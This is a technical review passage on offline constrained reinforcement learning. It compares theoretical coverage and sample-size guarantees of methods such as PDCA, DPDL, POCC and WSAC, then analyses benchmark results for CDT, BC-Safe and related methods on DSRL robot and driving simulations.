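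How this affects the required sample size $n$ depends on the theorem. If the error is proportional to $C^\pi/\sqrt n$, a coefficient of 1,024 multiplies $n$ by about a million. If the error is proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$, it multiplies $n$ by 1,024. Other theorems use the ratio's root mean square over the data, $C_2^\pi$, instead of its maximum. In those, $n$ grows in proportion to $(C_2^\pi)^2$, which is $(2+4+\dots+1024)/10$, or about 205, when the ten steps are weighted equally.

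Theorems also differ in which policies the data must cover. All-policy concentrability requires a finite bound on the coefficient of every candidate policy. Single-policy concentrability requires it only for one, normally the best policy that stays within the cost limit. If the drivers who chose correctly 90% of the time never steered into a barrier, the single-policy assumption holds because the data cover the correct route well, but the all-policy assumption fails because a policy that hits the barrier has an infinite coefficient.

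### Covering every policy

An early theorem of this kind comes from Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), whose method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe its two demanding assumptions. The data must cover every candidate policy, including policies that switch between candidates from one step to the next. The set of functions available to the critic must also be Bellman complete, which means that applying the critic's learning rule to any function in the set gives another function in the set. This is an awkward condition, because enlarging the set can break it. The required sample size is proportional to

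$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in total reward and total cost. For $\gamma=0.99$, the discount alone contributes a factor of $10^{20}$.

Hong and colleagues' own method, PDCA, reduces that factor to $10^8$ and does not require completeness. The critic's set of functions only has to contain the true reward and cost values of each candidate policy, a condition called realisability. A second set has to contain the visitation ratio of the best safe policy. PDCA also needs Slater's condition, that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The behaviour policy may be unsafe.

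PDCA still needs data that cover every candidate policy, because of how it sets the multiplier. After each policy update, it estimates the new policy's cost, then sets the multiplier to its maximum if the estimate is above the limit and to zero if it is below. Some of these intermediate policies may drive where no recorded driver went. If the estimated cost of one falls on the wrong side of the limit, PDCA sets the multiplier to the wrong value, even if the data cover the best policy perfectly.

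PDCA returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the intermediate policies at random before each episode and follows it throughout. Hong and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the data, the mixture's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most a multiple of $\epsilon$. A user can remove that excess by running the method with a slightly lower limit. The bound applies to the mixture's average cost, so some of its policies may individually exceed the limit.

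### Covering only the best safe policy

A method that never considers poorly covered policies doesn't need to estimate their costs. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) takes this approach with DPDL, a method for problems with finitely many states and actions. DPDL searches only among visitation patterns whose ratio to the data is below a chosen cap. If the cap is at least $C^*$, the coefficient of the best safe policy, that policy stays in the search. DPDL also aims for a cost slightly below the limit to leave room for estimation error.

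With high probability, the resulting policy has an expected cost within the limit, with no excess, and a reward within a multiple of $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For $|S|$ states and $I$ constraints, the required sample size is proportional to

$$\frac{(|S|+I)\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^4\varphi^2\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. ($|S|+I$ gives way to the number of state-action pairs where that is smaller.) The slack $\varphi$ measures how far below the limit some policy can stay. Halving the slack quadruples the data requirement.

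The same work proves a lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which it needs a number of samples proportional to $(|S|+I)C^*/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ to avoid either a reward error of $\epsilon$ or a substantial violation. The number of samples must therefore grow in proportion to $C^*$ in the worst case. The two bounds' dependence on the discount differs by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

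The proof uses many copies of one small decision. Each copy offers several pairs of actions and a default action worth nothing. In every pair, the first action is slightly good or slightly bad, depending on a hidden sign, and the second is always slightly bad. The constraints require the policy to use the second action at least as often as the first, and they cap how often it can use each. Because of the cap, a policy cannot rely on one good pair, so to do well it must learn the signs of a large share of the pairs. Chen and colleagues make the differences too small to detect with $n$ samples.

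A single cost limit, the usual case, adds only one to the term $|S|+I$, raising it from 1,000 to 1,001 in a problem with 1,000 states. This is because some optimal policy uses at most $|S|+I$ different state-action pairs, so one limit adds at most one pair to what the learner must get right.

The slack assumption, that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, is harder to drop. Chen and colleagues prove that without it, every algorithm has a problem on which its expected violation is positive for any finite sample size $n$ and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. For example, if the safest way to drive the car incurred exactly ten violations and the limit were ten, a learner would have to find that policy exactly, which it cannot do with certainty from a finite sample.

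A user of DPDL must also choose the cap without knowing $C^*$. If the cap is too low, the search excludes the best safe policy, and the bound then allows the cost to exceed the limit by as much as the reward lost by excluding it. An adaptive version starts with a low cap and doubles it until the policy passes a safety check and the reward stops improving. Ten doublings raise the cap from 1 to 1,024.

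Requiring a finite list of states is a severe restriction for a car or a robot. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, relax it by assuming that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The number of samples they need grows with $d^3$ instead of the number of states, and with $(C^*)^2$ instead of $C^*$. If the data cover the best safe policy, the learned policy's cost exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. To eliminate this excess, the data must cover two policies.

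### An absolute bound from unsafe recordings

*Safe and Efficient*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, presents POCC, a method that allows general function classes such as neural networks. Like COptiDICE, it reweights the recorded steps and requires the weights to be consistent with some policy. POCC relaxes this condition and the cost limit slightly to account for sampling error.

POCC's bound uses the average cost per step, $\bar J_c(\pi)=(1-\gamma)J_c(\pi)$, with a limit $\bar\kappa$ on the same scale. (For the car, ten violations in 200 steps correspond to about 0.05.) For an ordinary cost between 0 and 1, and with enough training iterations to make the optimisation error negligible, the bound is

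$$\bar J_c(\pi)\le\bar\kappa+\frac{6B\sqrt{2\ln(2|\mathcal W||\mathcal X|/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}$$

with high probability. $B$ is the largest weight allowed, which must be at least $C^*$. $|\mathcal W|$ and $|\mathcal X|$ are the sizes of two function classes, one for the weights and one for detecting inconsistent weights, and $\delta$ sets the probability of failure.

This bound depends on whether the recordings contain the steps that a good safe policy would take, even if every recording is unsafe as a whole. The behaviour policy's cost does not appear in it. In the earlier example, both half-clean laps are unsafe, but the policy that combines their clean halves uses steps that half the drivers took, so its coefficient is 2.

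Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on FrozenLake, an eight-by-eight grid in which an agent must reach a goal within 25 steps without falling into holes. Each fall added 1 to the agent's cost, and the cost limit was 0, but the agent could climb out and continue. Their datasets contained 200 trajectories of at most 50 steps, generated by mixtures of an optimal policy and a random one. POCC consistently found the optimal path, even when all the data came from the random policy. COptiDICE did well when the optimal policy made up 75% of the mixture, but failed to learn a safe policy from mostly random data.

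Random movement demonstrates the task poorly but covers a small grid well. If the goal is in the opposite corner, as in the standard version, the shortest route takes 14 moves, and a random agent would follow any given route of that length about once in 268 million attempts. But the learner doesn't need to see a whole route. The data contain up to 10,000 recorded steps for only 256 combinations of cell and move, an average of about 39 each. CDT would need recordings with the right totals of reward and cost, which are much rarer here than the individual moves.

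The result depends on the grid being small. In a junction problem with many more steps, random data would include the correct route so rarely that the bound would be useless. If every recorded driver takes a bend too fast, $C^*$ may be infinite, and none of these absolute bounds applies.

Zhang and colleagues also present their error as smaller than that of PDCA and DPDL by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. This improvement seems to come from a difference in units, because their error is measured in cost per step and the other two are measured in total discounted cost, which is larger by exactly that factor. On a common scale, all three errors depend on $1-\gamma$ in the same way.

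### WSAC and safe robust policy improvement

The relative guarantee of Wei and colleagues is for a method called WSAC. It holds for a wide range of settings of the method's pessimism, so they call it safe robust policy improvement. In place of an adjustable multiplier, WSAC uses a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ and maximises

$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_r)-\lambda\max\{0,\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f_c)\},\qquad \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_\mu[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)].$$

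The functions $f_r$ and $f_c$ are critics for reward and cost. $\mathcal L_\mu$ compares the action $\pi$ would take with the recorded one, averaged over the data. The penalty applies only if the policy's actions appear more costly than the recorded ones. Among functions that fit the data reasonably well, training selects a reward critic that makes the new policy look least rewarding and a cost critic that makes it look most costly.

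With exact knowledge of the data distribution and critics that can represent the true values, the guarantee follows in three steps, if reward per step lies between 0 and 1:

1. The behaviour policy has an objective value of 0, because comparing it with itself gives no difference in reward or cost. The policy that WSAC selects must therefore have a value of at least 0.
2. Because the reward critic is pessimistic, the selected policy's true gain in reward is at least as large as its estimated gain. The estimated gain is at least the penalty, so reward cannot fall.
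3. The gain in reward is at most 1, so the penalty is at most 1 and the estimated increase in cost is at most $1/\lambda$. The true increase is no larger, because the cost critic overstates it.

Wei and colleagues show that the learned policy's excess cost, the part above the limit, is at most the behaviour policy's excess plus $1/\lambda$. If the recorded drivers exceed the limit by 0.3 per step and $\lambda=100$, the theorem guarantees only that the learned policy exceeds it by at most 0.31. For the car, with a limit of 0.05 per step, this bound works out to about 72 violations in 200 steps, compared with the drivers' 70 and the 10 that the limit permits.

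Nothing in the objective pushes the cost below that of the drivers. The limit doesn't affect the objective either, because subtracting a constant from every cost changes both sides of the comparison equally. A policy may still become safer if the safer actions also earn more reward. That could explain why, in a small test by Wei and colleagues, WSAC learned a safe, improved policy even when its data came from an unsafe mixture of an optimal policy and a random one.

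For a finite dataset, the slack rises from $1/\lambda$ to $1/((1-\gamma)\lambda)$, in addition to the statistical and optimisation errors. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=100$, the slack is 1. A car that commits a violation at every step has a cost of 1 on this scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the slack to 0.01 requires $\lambda=10{,}000$, and a heavier penalty can make the optimisation converge more slowly.

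One large advantage of the relative guarantee is that the data always cover the behaviour policy. A user with recordings from careful drivers doesn't have to assume anything about how well the data cover an unknown optimal policy. If those drivers stay below the safety limit by more than the slack and the errors combined, the learned policy is also safe in absolute terms.

WSAC takes the reference policy as an input and must be able to query its action in any state. Wei and colleagues point out that the comparison can be with any covered reference policy, including the optimal safe one, but someone who could supply that policy would have no need to learn one. The more realistic use is to start from an existing controller that is known to be safe and look for a policy with more reward.

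### Do multiplier methods need full coverage?

Wei and colleagues chose a fixed penalty partly because they conjecture that primal-dual methods, which update a policy and a multiplier in turn, cannot relax the all-policy coverage assumption. One of their reasons is that the proof for PDCA needs accurate costs for every intermediate policy. The other is that a primal-dual method has the form of a two-player game, and Cui and Du (2022) had shown that covering a single strategy is not enough to solve such games from fixed data.

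The conjecture is false as worded. DPDL, Hong and Tewari's linear method, and POCC are all primal-dual methods that need coverage of only the best safe policy. DPDL was published two years before the conjecture, and three of POCC's authors also worked on WSAC.

The comparison with two-player games is also weaker than it looks. In an ordinary game, an opponent's unfamiliar move can lead to states that are missing from the data. A multiplier only changes the relative weight of reward and cost, which are both in the data, and never acts in the environment.

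POCC avoids the problem of intermediate policies because its multiplier responds to the cost of the current weights, not the cost of a policy. The weights' cost is an average over recorded steps with no weight above $B$, so it can always be estimated from the data. Early in training, the weights may not correspond to any possible policy, but this is harmless as long as the final weights are nearly consistent.

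POCC needs other assumptions instead. For every set of weights, the second function class must contain a function that detects any inconsistency in those weights. The theorem also assumes that the behaviour policy is known, because the program needs it to turn weights into a policy. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimated the behaviour policy by counting how often each action occurred in each state. Counting works on a grid of 64 cells, but not for a robot that never visits the same state twice. POCC therefore answers the conjecture under its own assumptions, but it remains open whether methods like PDCA, which evaluate each intermediate policy with a critic, could work with less coverage.

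Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, remove the need to know the behaviour policy. Their method, PDOCRL, learns the weights and the policy together instead of deriving one from the other. They show that the usual alternative, cloning recorded actions in proportion to their weights as COptiDICE does, can fail however large the dataset is. In their example, cloning chooses between two policies based on which of two equally likely steps appears more often in the data, and it picks the bad policy with probability at least 1/4.

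Ko and colleagues also found that primal-dual training can end with a bad policy even when its function classes contain the correct solution. In one example, training can stop at a policy with a value of 5/8 when the best policy has a value of 1. The bad policy makes a poor choice in a state that is wrongly treated as never visited under its learned weights, and the critic cannot detect the error with the only value function available to it. PDOCRL rules this out by requiring a critic that can represent the values of every candidate policy. With that assumption and Slater's condition, the dataset needs to cover only one optimal policy, rather than every policy.

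The table compares the guarantees, where $\epsilon$ is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The third column shows how the required sample size depends on coverage, with the resulting factor for the ten junctions with random drivers in brackets. The column leaves out everything else that affects sample size, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Data must cover | Sample size grows with | Bound on true cost |
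|---|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | Every policy | $C$ (1,024) | Limit + $\epsilon$ |
| PDCA | Every policy | $C_2^2$ (205) | Limit + $\epsilon$, or the limit itself after tightening |
| DPDL | Best safe policy | $C^*$ (1,024) | The limit itself |
| Hong and Tewari's linear method | Best safe policy | $(C^*)^2$ (about 1 million) | Limit + $\epsilon$ |
| POCC | Best safe policy | $B^2$ (at least about 1 million) | Limit + $\epsilon$ |
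| PDOCRL | Best safe policy | $(C^*)^2$ (about 1 million) | Limit + $\epsilon$ |
| WSAC | Reference policy | $C_2^2$ (1 for the behaviour policy) | Reference policy's cost + slack + $\epsilon$ |

### From the theorems to working programs

The bounds describe how data requirements grow, but they are much too loose for deciding how many recordings to collect. With well-covered data ($B=3$), $\gamma=0.99$ and a logarithm equal to 20, POCC's bound requires about 1.3 trillion recorded steps to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 per step, which is one violation in the discounted total. With $B=1{,}024$, it requires more than 100,000 times as many.

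Users also can't check the main assumption directly, because $C^*$ depends on where the best safe policy would go, and they are still trying to find that policy. DPDL's adaptive version addresses this for small problems. For larger ones, users can test the finished policy on held-out data without knowing $C^*$, although the data must cover the policy being tested.

Most of these theorems also assume that the recorded steps are independent draws, but consecutive steps of a real lap are closely related. Chen and colleagues extend DPDL to a single long recording. The required sample size then grows with the square of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the recording no longer depends on where it began. A mixing time of 50 steps multiplies it by 2,500.

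The programs that researchers test on robots also differ from the algorithms in the proofs, as they use neural networks and approximate updates instead of exact optimisations. On a task in which a car drives in a circle, the practical version of PDCA had an average cost of 2.42 times the limit, while CDT, which has no theorem, averaged 0.95 times the limit. The practical version of PDOCRL stayed within the limit on all eight of its robot tasks, but its normalised reward was 0.1 or less on four of them.

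## Benchmark results on broad datasets

The proofs don't cover the programs researchers actually run, so most of the evidence about those programs comes from simulated tests. Nearly all of these tests use datasets designed to include behaviour at many levels of safety cost, which suits CDT particularly well.

### Making the data

For the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues trained a safe-learning agent by trial and error in a simulator while gradually raising its cost threshold. In Car-Run, the task with the car from the running example, the threshold rose from 5 to 80 between rounds 50 and 400 of training. They stored every trajectory, including the early failures, divided the plane of reward and cost into a grid, and kept a fixed number of randomly chosen trajectories from each cell.

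The DSRL collection applies the same method more widely. Liu and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms, including CPO, at many thresholds, and enforced a minimum level of randomness to keep the agents' behaviour varied. After merging and filtering, the 38 datasets contain about 75,000 trajectories. The trajectories in the nine driving datasets come instead from a rule-based driver whose aggressiveness the researchers varied.

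The filter helps CDT because CDT needs trajectories that end near its target. Suppose one cell holds 1,000 trajectories with a cost of about 60 and another holds 10 with a cost of about 10. If the filter keeps 10 from each, the share of low-cost trajectories rises from 1% to 50%, and the factor $1/\alpha+2$ in the bound on CDT's error falls from 103 to 4. The filter also helps relabelling, which needs a good trajectory at or below every cost target it draws.

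In random environments, the same filter can bias methods that estimate costs. The earlier gamble has a cost of 0 with probability 0.1 and 20 otherwise, so a thousand gambles would produce about 100 recordings with no cost and 900 with a cost of 20. If the filter keeps 100 of each, a cost critic would estimate an average cost of 10 instead of the true 18. The ideal CDT is unaffected, because randomly removing recordings within a cell does not change which actions led to that result. Liu and colleagues do not measure this effect, which should be small in tasks with little randomness.

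Few real datasets would be this broad. A company's driving logs would come mostly from careful drivers, and nobody would risk the crashes involved in having hundreds of half-trained agents drive real cars to collect the missing data.

### The original CDT experiment

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared CDT with other methods on five tasks. In three, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot runs between two boundaries. In the other two, a car or a drone follows a circle but must stay within a region narrower than the circle. The limit was 10 violations per episode. Each score averages three training runs, with 20 test episodes per run. The last three rows of the table show versions of CDT with one component removed (ablations).

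| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| BC-Safe | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 |
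| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 |

CDT's average cost was 0.72, compared with 4.42 for a Decision Transformer with only a cost token added. Much of that gap comes from Car-Run, where the simpler model scored 11.83, or about 118 violations in 200 steps. Without Car-Run, the averages are 0.79 for CDT and 2.57 for the simpler model, which still broke the limit on every task.

Car-Run distorts the results of the deterministic-action ablation even more. That version scored 17.53 on Car-Run but averaged only 1.30 over the other four tasks. Both models earned slightly more reward on Car-Run than any recorded trajectory, and no trajectory in the DSRL dataset for the same task has more than 40 violations, so these cars were probably driving in ways that nobody had recorded. This fits Liu and colleagues' conjecture that deterministic policies are more prone to dangerous unfamiliar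 actions, but most of the support comes from a single task.

The evidence for relabelling is more consistent. Without it, cost was between 1.35 and 1.89 on all five tasks. Removing the entropy term made almost no difference, though cost on one task rose just over the limit, to 1.07. A small effect is expected if the term only slightly widens the distribution of actions.

BC-Safe, which clones only the recordings that meet the limit, is CDT's most serious competitor here. It was also safe on all five tasks, and its average cost was lower. CDT earned 12 more points of reward on average, but about half of that advantage came from the task where a drone runs between boundaries, on which CDT earned 63.6 and BC-Safe 32.7. On the other four tasks, CDT's average advantage was 7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that CDT learns more than it could by copying safe data, and the reward figures support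 this. But the experiment provides no evidence that CDT is safer than BC-Safe.

### Changing the limit without retraining

BC-Safe needs retraining whenever the limit changes. To test whether CDT avoids this, Liu and colleagues kept the reward target fixed and varied the cost target. They compared CDT with a simpler behavior-cloning network that takes the current state and the recording's total cost as inputs.

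CDT's actual cost rose and fell with the target and stayed below it. When the target exceeded the highest cost in the data, CDT's cost levelled off. The simpler network adapted fairly well to targets within the range of the data, but beyond that range, its cost rose sharply on Car-Run and its reward dropped on other tasks.

A second test fixed the cost target and raised the reward target. Without relabelling, cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit. With relabelling, reward levelled off and cost stayed within the limit, even when the reward target was unrealistically high.

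These tests are good evidence that one network can serve several limits, but the evidence is limited in two ways. First, the tests extrapolated to more permissive limits, whereas an operator worried about safety is more likely to want a limit stricter than anything in the data. Second, the tasks come from BulletSafetyGym, a set of robot simulations that the DSRL paper describes as largely deterministic. The theorems on target conditioning predict that targets will be achieved in such environments, provided the data cover them.

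### The DSRL benchmark

DSRL is a harder test because it includes more random tasks and longer episodes. Of its 38 tasks, 21 come from SafetyGymnasium, eight from BulletSafetyGym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Liu and colleagues tested every method at three limits per task: 20, 40 and 80 on SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 on the other two. They trained the other methods separately for each limit, while CDT used the same network for all three. Every score is an average over 180 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs at each of the three limits.

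CDT's average cost is above the limit on 10 of the 23 tasks in the paper's main table: all four Button tasks, all four Goal tasks, one Push task and one Circle task. In the full results, it is above the limit on 17 of 38 tasks. The next table gives the average normalised costs for each simulator and the number of tasks on which each method was safe. The last column counts only safe tasks with a normalised reward above 0.1, which excludes policies that are safe because they do almost nothing.

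| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks | Safe, reward above 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning all data | 3.03 | 3.36 | 2.06 | 7 | 7 |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 31 | 26 |
| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 21 | 20 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 | 8 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 | 14 | 5 |
| CPQ | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 20 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 | 8 | 8 |

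(The earlier figures of 2.30 and 0.60 for the two cloning methods cover only the 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks in the main table.)

BC-Safe was again the safest method that still earned some reward. The DSRL paper's appendix says BC-Safe's cost is below the limit on every task, but the accompanying table shows seven exceptions, two of them with costs more than three times the limit. Compounding mistakes could explain these exceptions, as could training recordings that stayed under the limit by luck.

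CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe on 35 of the 38 tasks, but under the usual ranking, which puts safety first, it wins on 20, loses on 17, and ties on one. Liu and colleagues' summary that CDT outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks is therefore only narrowly true under that ranking.

BCQ-Lagrangian met the limit on eight tasks, one more than behavior cloning on all the data. It exceeded the limit 18-fold on a task where a simulated cheetah must not run too fast. CPQ met the limit on 20 tasks, nearly as many as CDT, but its reward was 0.1 or less on 14 of them. On all nine driving tasks, CPQ earned less than the lowest return recorded for the task, while COptiDICE exceeded the limit.

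CDT's failures on Button and Goal tasks may be partly due to luck in the data. The robot and its surroundings start in random positions, so in a Goal task the robot sometimes has a clear path to its destination and gets there without a violation. Liu and colleagues point out that the datasets therefore contain recordings whose high reward and low cost owe much to a favourable start. The datasets may contain no recordings that achieve the same reward and cost targets from an unfavourable start.

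Random starts cannot be the whole explanation, because the Push tasks have them too and CDT was safe on three of the four. It failed on three of the four SafetyGymnasium Circle tasks, which are defined almost identically to the BulletSafetyGym ones. A car driving in a circle had costs of 1.73 and 2.53 in the two SafetyGymnasium versions and 0.95 in BulletSafetyGym. Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps, which give small errors more chances to accumulate.

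The benchmark also allows a rough safety comparison between CDT and the behaviour policy. CDT had a higher cost than the clone of all the data, an imperfect stand-in for that policy, on 10 of the 38 tasks. On one Goal task, CDT's cost was 1.21 and the clone's was 0.33. CDT earned much more reward there (0.66 against 0.39), so the extra violations may come from pursuing higher reward. Whatever the reason, users cannot assume that CDT will be at least as safe as imitation.

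### Later comparisons

Many papers from 2025 and 2026 include CDT as a baseline, but they may not all have tested it independently. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reran two other baselines because their published results lacked standard deviations or some of the tasks, which suggests that its CDT figures are the published ones. Its formula for normalised cost also scales a policy's cost between a minimum and a maximum instead of dividing it by the limit. Unless the formula is a misprint, a value of 1 no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

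Keswani and colleagues, who introduce a method called FOCAL, report the worst results for CDT. They use stricter cost limits of 10 on SafetyGymnasium and 5 on the other two simulators. CDT's average costs on the three simulators were 3.65, 2.09 and 1.45, and it exceeded the limit on 16 of 26 tasks.

These figures probably do not come from a fresh run. In 25 of the 26 rows, the standard deviation of CDT's cost matches the one published with the DSRL results to two decimal places, although the limits and average costs differ. Separate experiments would not produce such a match by chance. The paper takes its limits from FISOR, an earlier method, so the averages may come from earlier work too.

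If the averages are right, they cast doubt on CDT's ability to adapt to new limits on the harder tasks. Suppose a policy ignored its cost target and always committed $C$ violations. Its DSRL score on a SafetyGymnasium task would be

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20}+\frac{C}{40}+\frac{C}{80}\right)\approx0.029\,C .$$

The results show no sign that a stricter limit reduced CDT's violations on the two tasks in which a car presses buttons. On the harder task, CDT's DSRL score was 1.58, or about 54 violations. With the limit lowered to 10, Keswani and colleagues report a score of 12.87, or about 129 violations. On the easier task, the corresponding figures are 55 and 71 violations.

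The same results suggest that the data are not always the cause of high costs. On the easier task in which a car drives to a goal, FOCAL earned about the same reward as CDT (0.61 against 0.60), but its cost was 0.80 compared with CDT's 3.15. FOCAL and FISOR both estimate which states are still safe, and both stayed within the limit on average on all 26 tasks.

Some other papers ran CDT themselves, or probably did. *OSIL* (2026), which learns from examples of undesirable behaviour, used the CDT code released by Liu and colleagues. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* used the DSRL implementations of its baselines where available, and CDT is one of them. Such runs test whether others can reproduce the results, but any mistake in the shared code would carry over. The CDT tests in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* also appear to be new runs.

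These comparisons are hard to combine because their test conditions differ. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a limit of 10 on every task, which is half of DSRL's strictest limit for SafetyGymnasium. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes CDT only in a separate comparison, with tighter limits than the main one. The method in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had a lower cost than CDT in most environments. That paper reports average results separately for each of three limits, which is more informative than a single average over all three.

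All of these experiments took place in simulators, and there appears to be no published test of CDT on a physical robot or vehicle. In the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues call for real-world datasets. A physical test would show how much delayed or faulty cost measurements degrade CDT's performance.

### What the averages hide

When results are averaged over three cost limits, a policy can exceed the strictest one without the average showing it, even if the policy does not adjust to its cost target at all. For example, a policy that always committed 34 violations on a SafetyGymnasium task would score 0.99, which counts as safe.

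Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. CDT's mean cost over all 38 DSRL tasks is also 0.99, even though its cost was above the limit on 17 of them. A very low cost on the cheetah task lowers the mean but doesn't make a policy safer on a Button task.

An average over training runs can also hide a bad policy. On the harder task in which a car drives to a goal, Keswani and colleagues report an average cost for FOCAL of 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs. Since costs cannot be negative, this is possible only if one run had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two were close to zero. FOCAL counts as safe on this task, but one of its three policies incurred almost twice the permitted cost, and a user who trained only one policy would not know whether it was safe.

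Averages over episodes are also uncertain. In the original CDT experiment, the drone flying in a circle averaged 8.8 violations over 60 episodes. If the standard deviation between episodes were 10 violations, an approximate 95% interval for the true average would run from 6.3 to 11.3, which includes values above the limit of 10. The interval should be wider still if the three training runs produced noticeably different policies.

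DSRL chose each method's settings by running trained policies in the simulator, to show the best that method could do. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't do this and would have to choose settings without knowing how many violations each one causes.

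## Experiments with poor behaviour data

Researchers have tested how the methods perform on worse data by deleting safe recordings from the broad benchmark datasets, falsifying costs, thinning out the data or removing the violations. Costs below are multiples of the limit unless described as counts of violations.

### Mostly unsafe recordings

In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues trained behaviour-cloning policies on five selections of recordings from each of their original five tasks, with the usual limit of 10 violations per episode.

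| Recordings cloned | Average reward | Average cost | Lowest and highest cost on a task | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 78.8 | 1.03 | 0.01 to 2.81 | 3 |
| Within the limit (BC-Safe) | 71.0 | 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.74 | 5 |
| High cost only | 84.5 | 3.29 | 2.52 to 4.17 | 0 |
| Near the limit | 79.5 | 1.14 | 0.00 to 3.57 | 3 |
| Near the Pareto frontier | 88.9 | 2.24 | 1.51 to 3.44 | 0 |

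Cloning only the high-cost recordings led to about 33 violations per episode and broke the limit on every task, as expected. Cloning only the recordings near the limit showed that the cost of the recordings is a poor predictor of the cost of their clone. If a clone reproduced the cost of its data, the row for these clones would be close to 1 on every task, but they averaged anywhere from 0 to 36 violations. The 36 came from Drone-Run, in which a drone runs between two boundaries. On the same task, a clone of all the data averaged only 3 violations, although it had learned from many higher-cost recordings. One possible reason is that a narrow selection gives the clone fewer examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

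In a second test, Liu and colleagues improved the data instead of worsening it. From the Drone-Run and Ant-Run datasets, they deleted every recording that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than the recordings exactly at the limit. Very costly recordings could remain if their reward was low. The highest-reward recording in each dataset was now a safe one, and $\epsilon$ rose from $-0.040$ to $0.189$ on Ant-Run and from $-0.281$ to $0.102$ on Drone-Run. They then trained three methods that optimize for reward and ignore cost.

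| Method | Cost, full data | Cost, reduced data | Reward, full data | Reward, reduced data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision Transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| BCQ | 4.20 | 0.85 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 | 66.6 | 58.7 |

All three became much safer without any information about cost, because high reward now went with safe behaviour. Two small failures don't show in the averages, a cost of 1.03 for the Decision Transformer on Drone-Run and 1.19 for BCQ on Ant-Run. These results support the conjecture that a larger $\epsilon$ makes a task easier, but only on two tasks. It also depends on Liu and colleagues' stated assumption that the learner can hardly earn more than the best safe recording. A learner that stitches recordings together well might earn more by breaking the limit.

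Neither test trains CDT on unsafe recordings alone. Cloning has no cost target, so the high-cost clones can't show whether CDT would drive more carefully than the driving in its data if given a lower cost target. The closest experiment keeps a few safe recordings.

### Few safe recordings

Yao and colleagues call it "safe dataset mismatch" when the behaviour in a dataset differs from that of the best safe policy. Besides tempting datasets, they define conservative ones, which come from policies with lower reward and lower cost than the best safe policy. Their experiments use six BulletSafetyGym tasks, with datasets built mainly from DSRL. The tempting versions contain few safe recordings, the conservative versions lack high-reward recordings, and a "hybrid" version has few recordings of medium reward and medium cost.

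The next table gives averages over the six tasks for the tempting data, with a limit of 20 violations. The last two methods train on generated data.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning all data | 0.71 | 2.7 | 0 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.65 | 4.4 | 0 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.78 | 3.2 | 0 |
| CPQ | 0.34 | 1.5 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 0.64 | 2.3 | 2 |
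| CDT | 0.63 | 2.4 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.5 | 5 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian on data from a simpler generator | 0.41 | 1.8 | 1 |
| OASIS | 0.55 | 0.5 | 6 |

With tempting data, CDT exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. With the full DSRL data, it exceeded the limit on two of the same tasks, and its average cost was 0.93. The comparison is rough because DSRL averages over limits of 10, 20 and 40, but CDT's cost was higher with tempting data on every task. On Car-Run, which uses the running example's car, the cost barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.67, while on Car-Circle it rose from 0.95 to 2.39.

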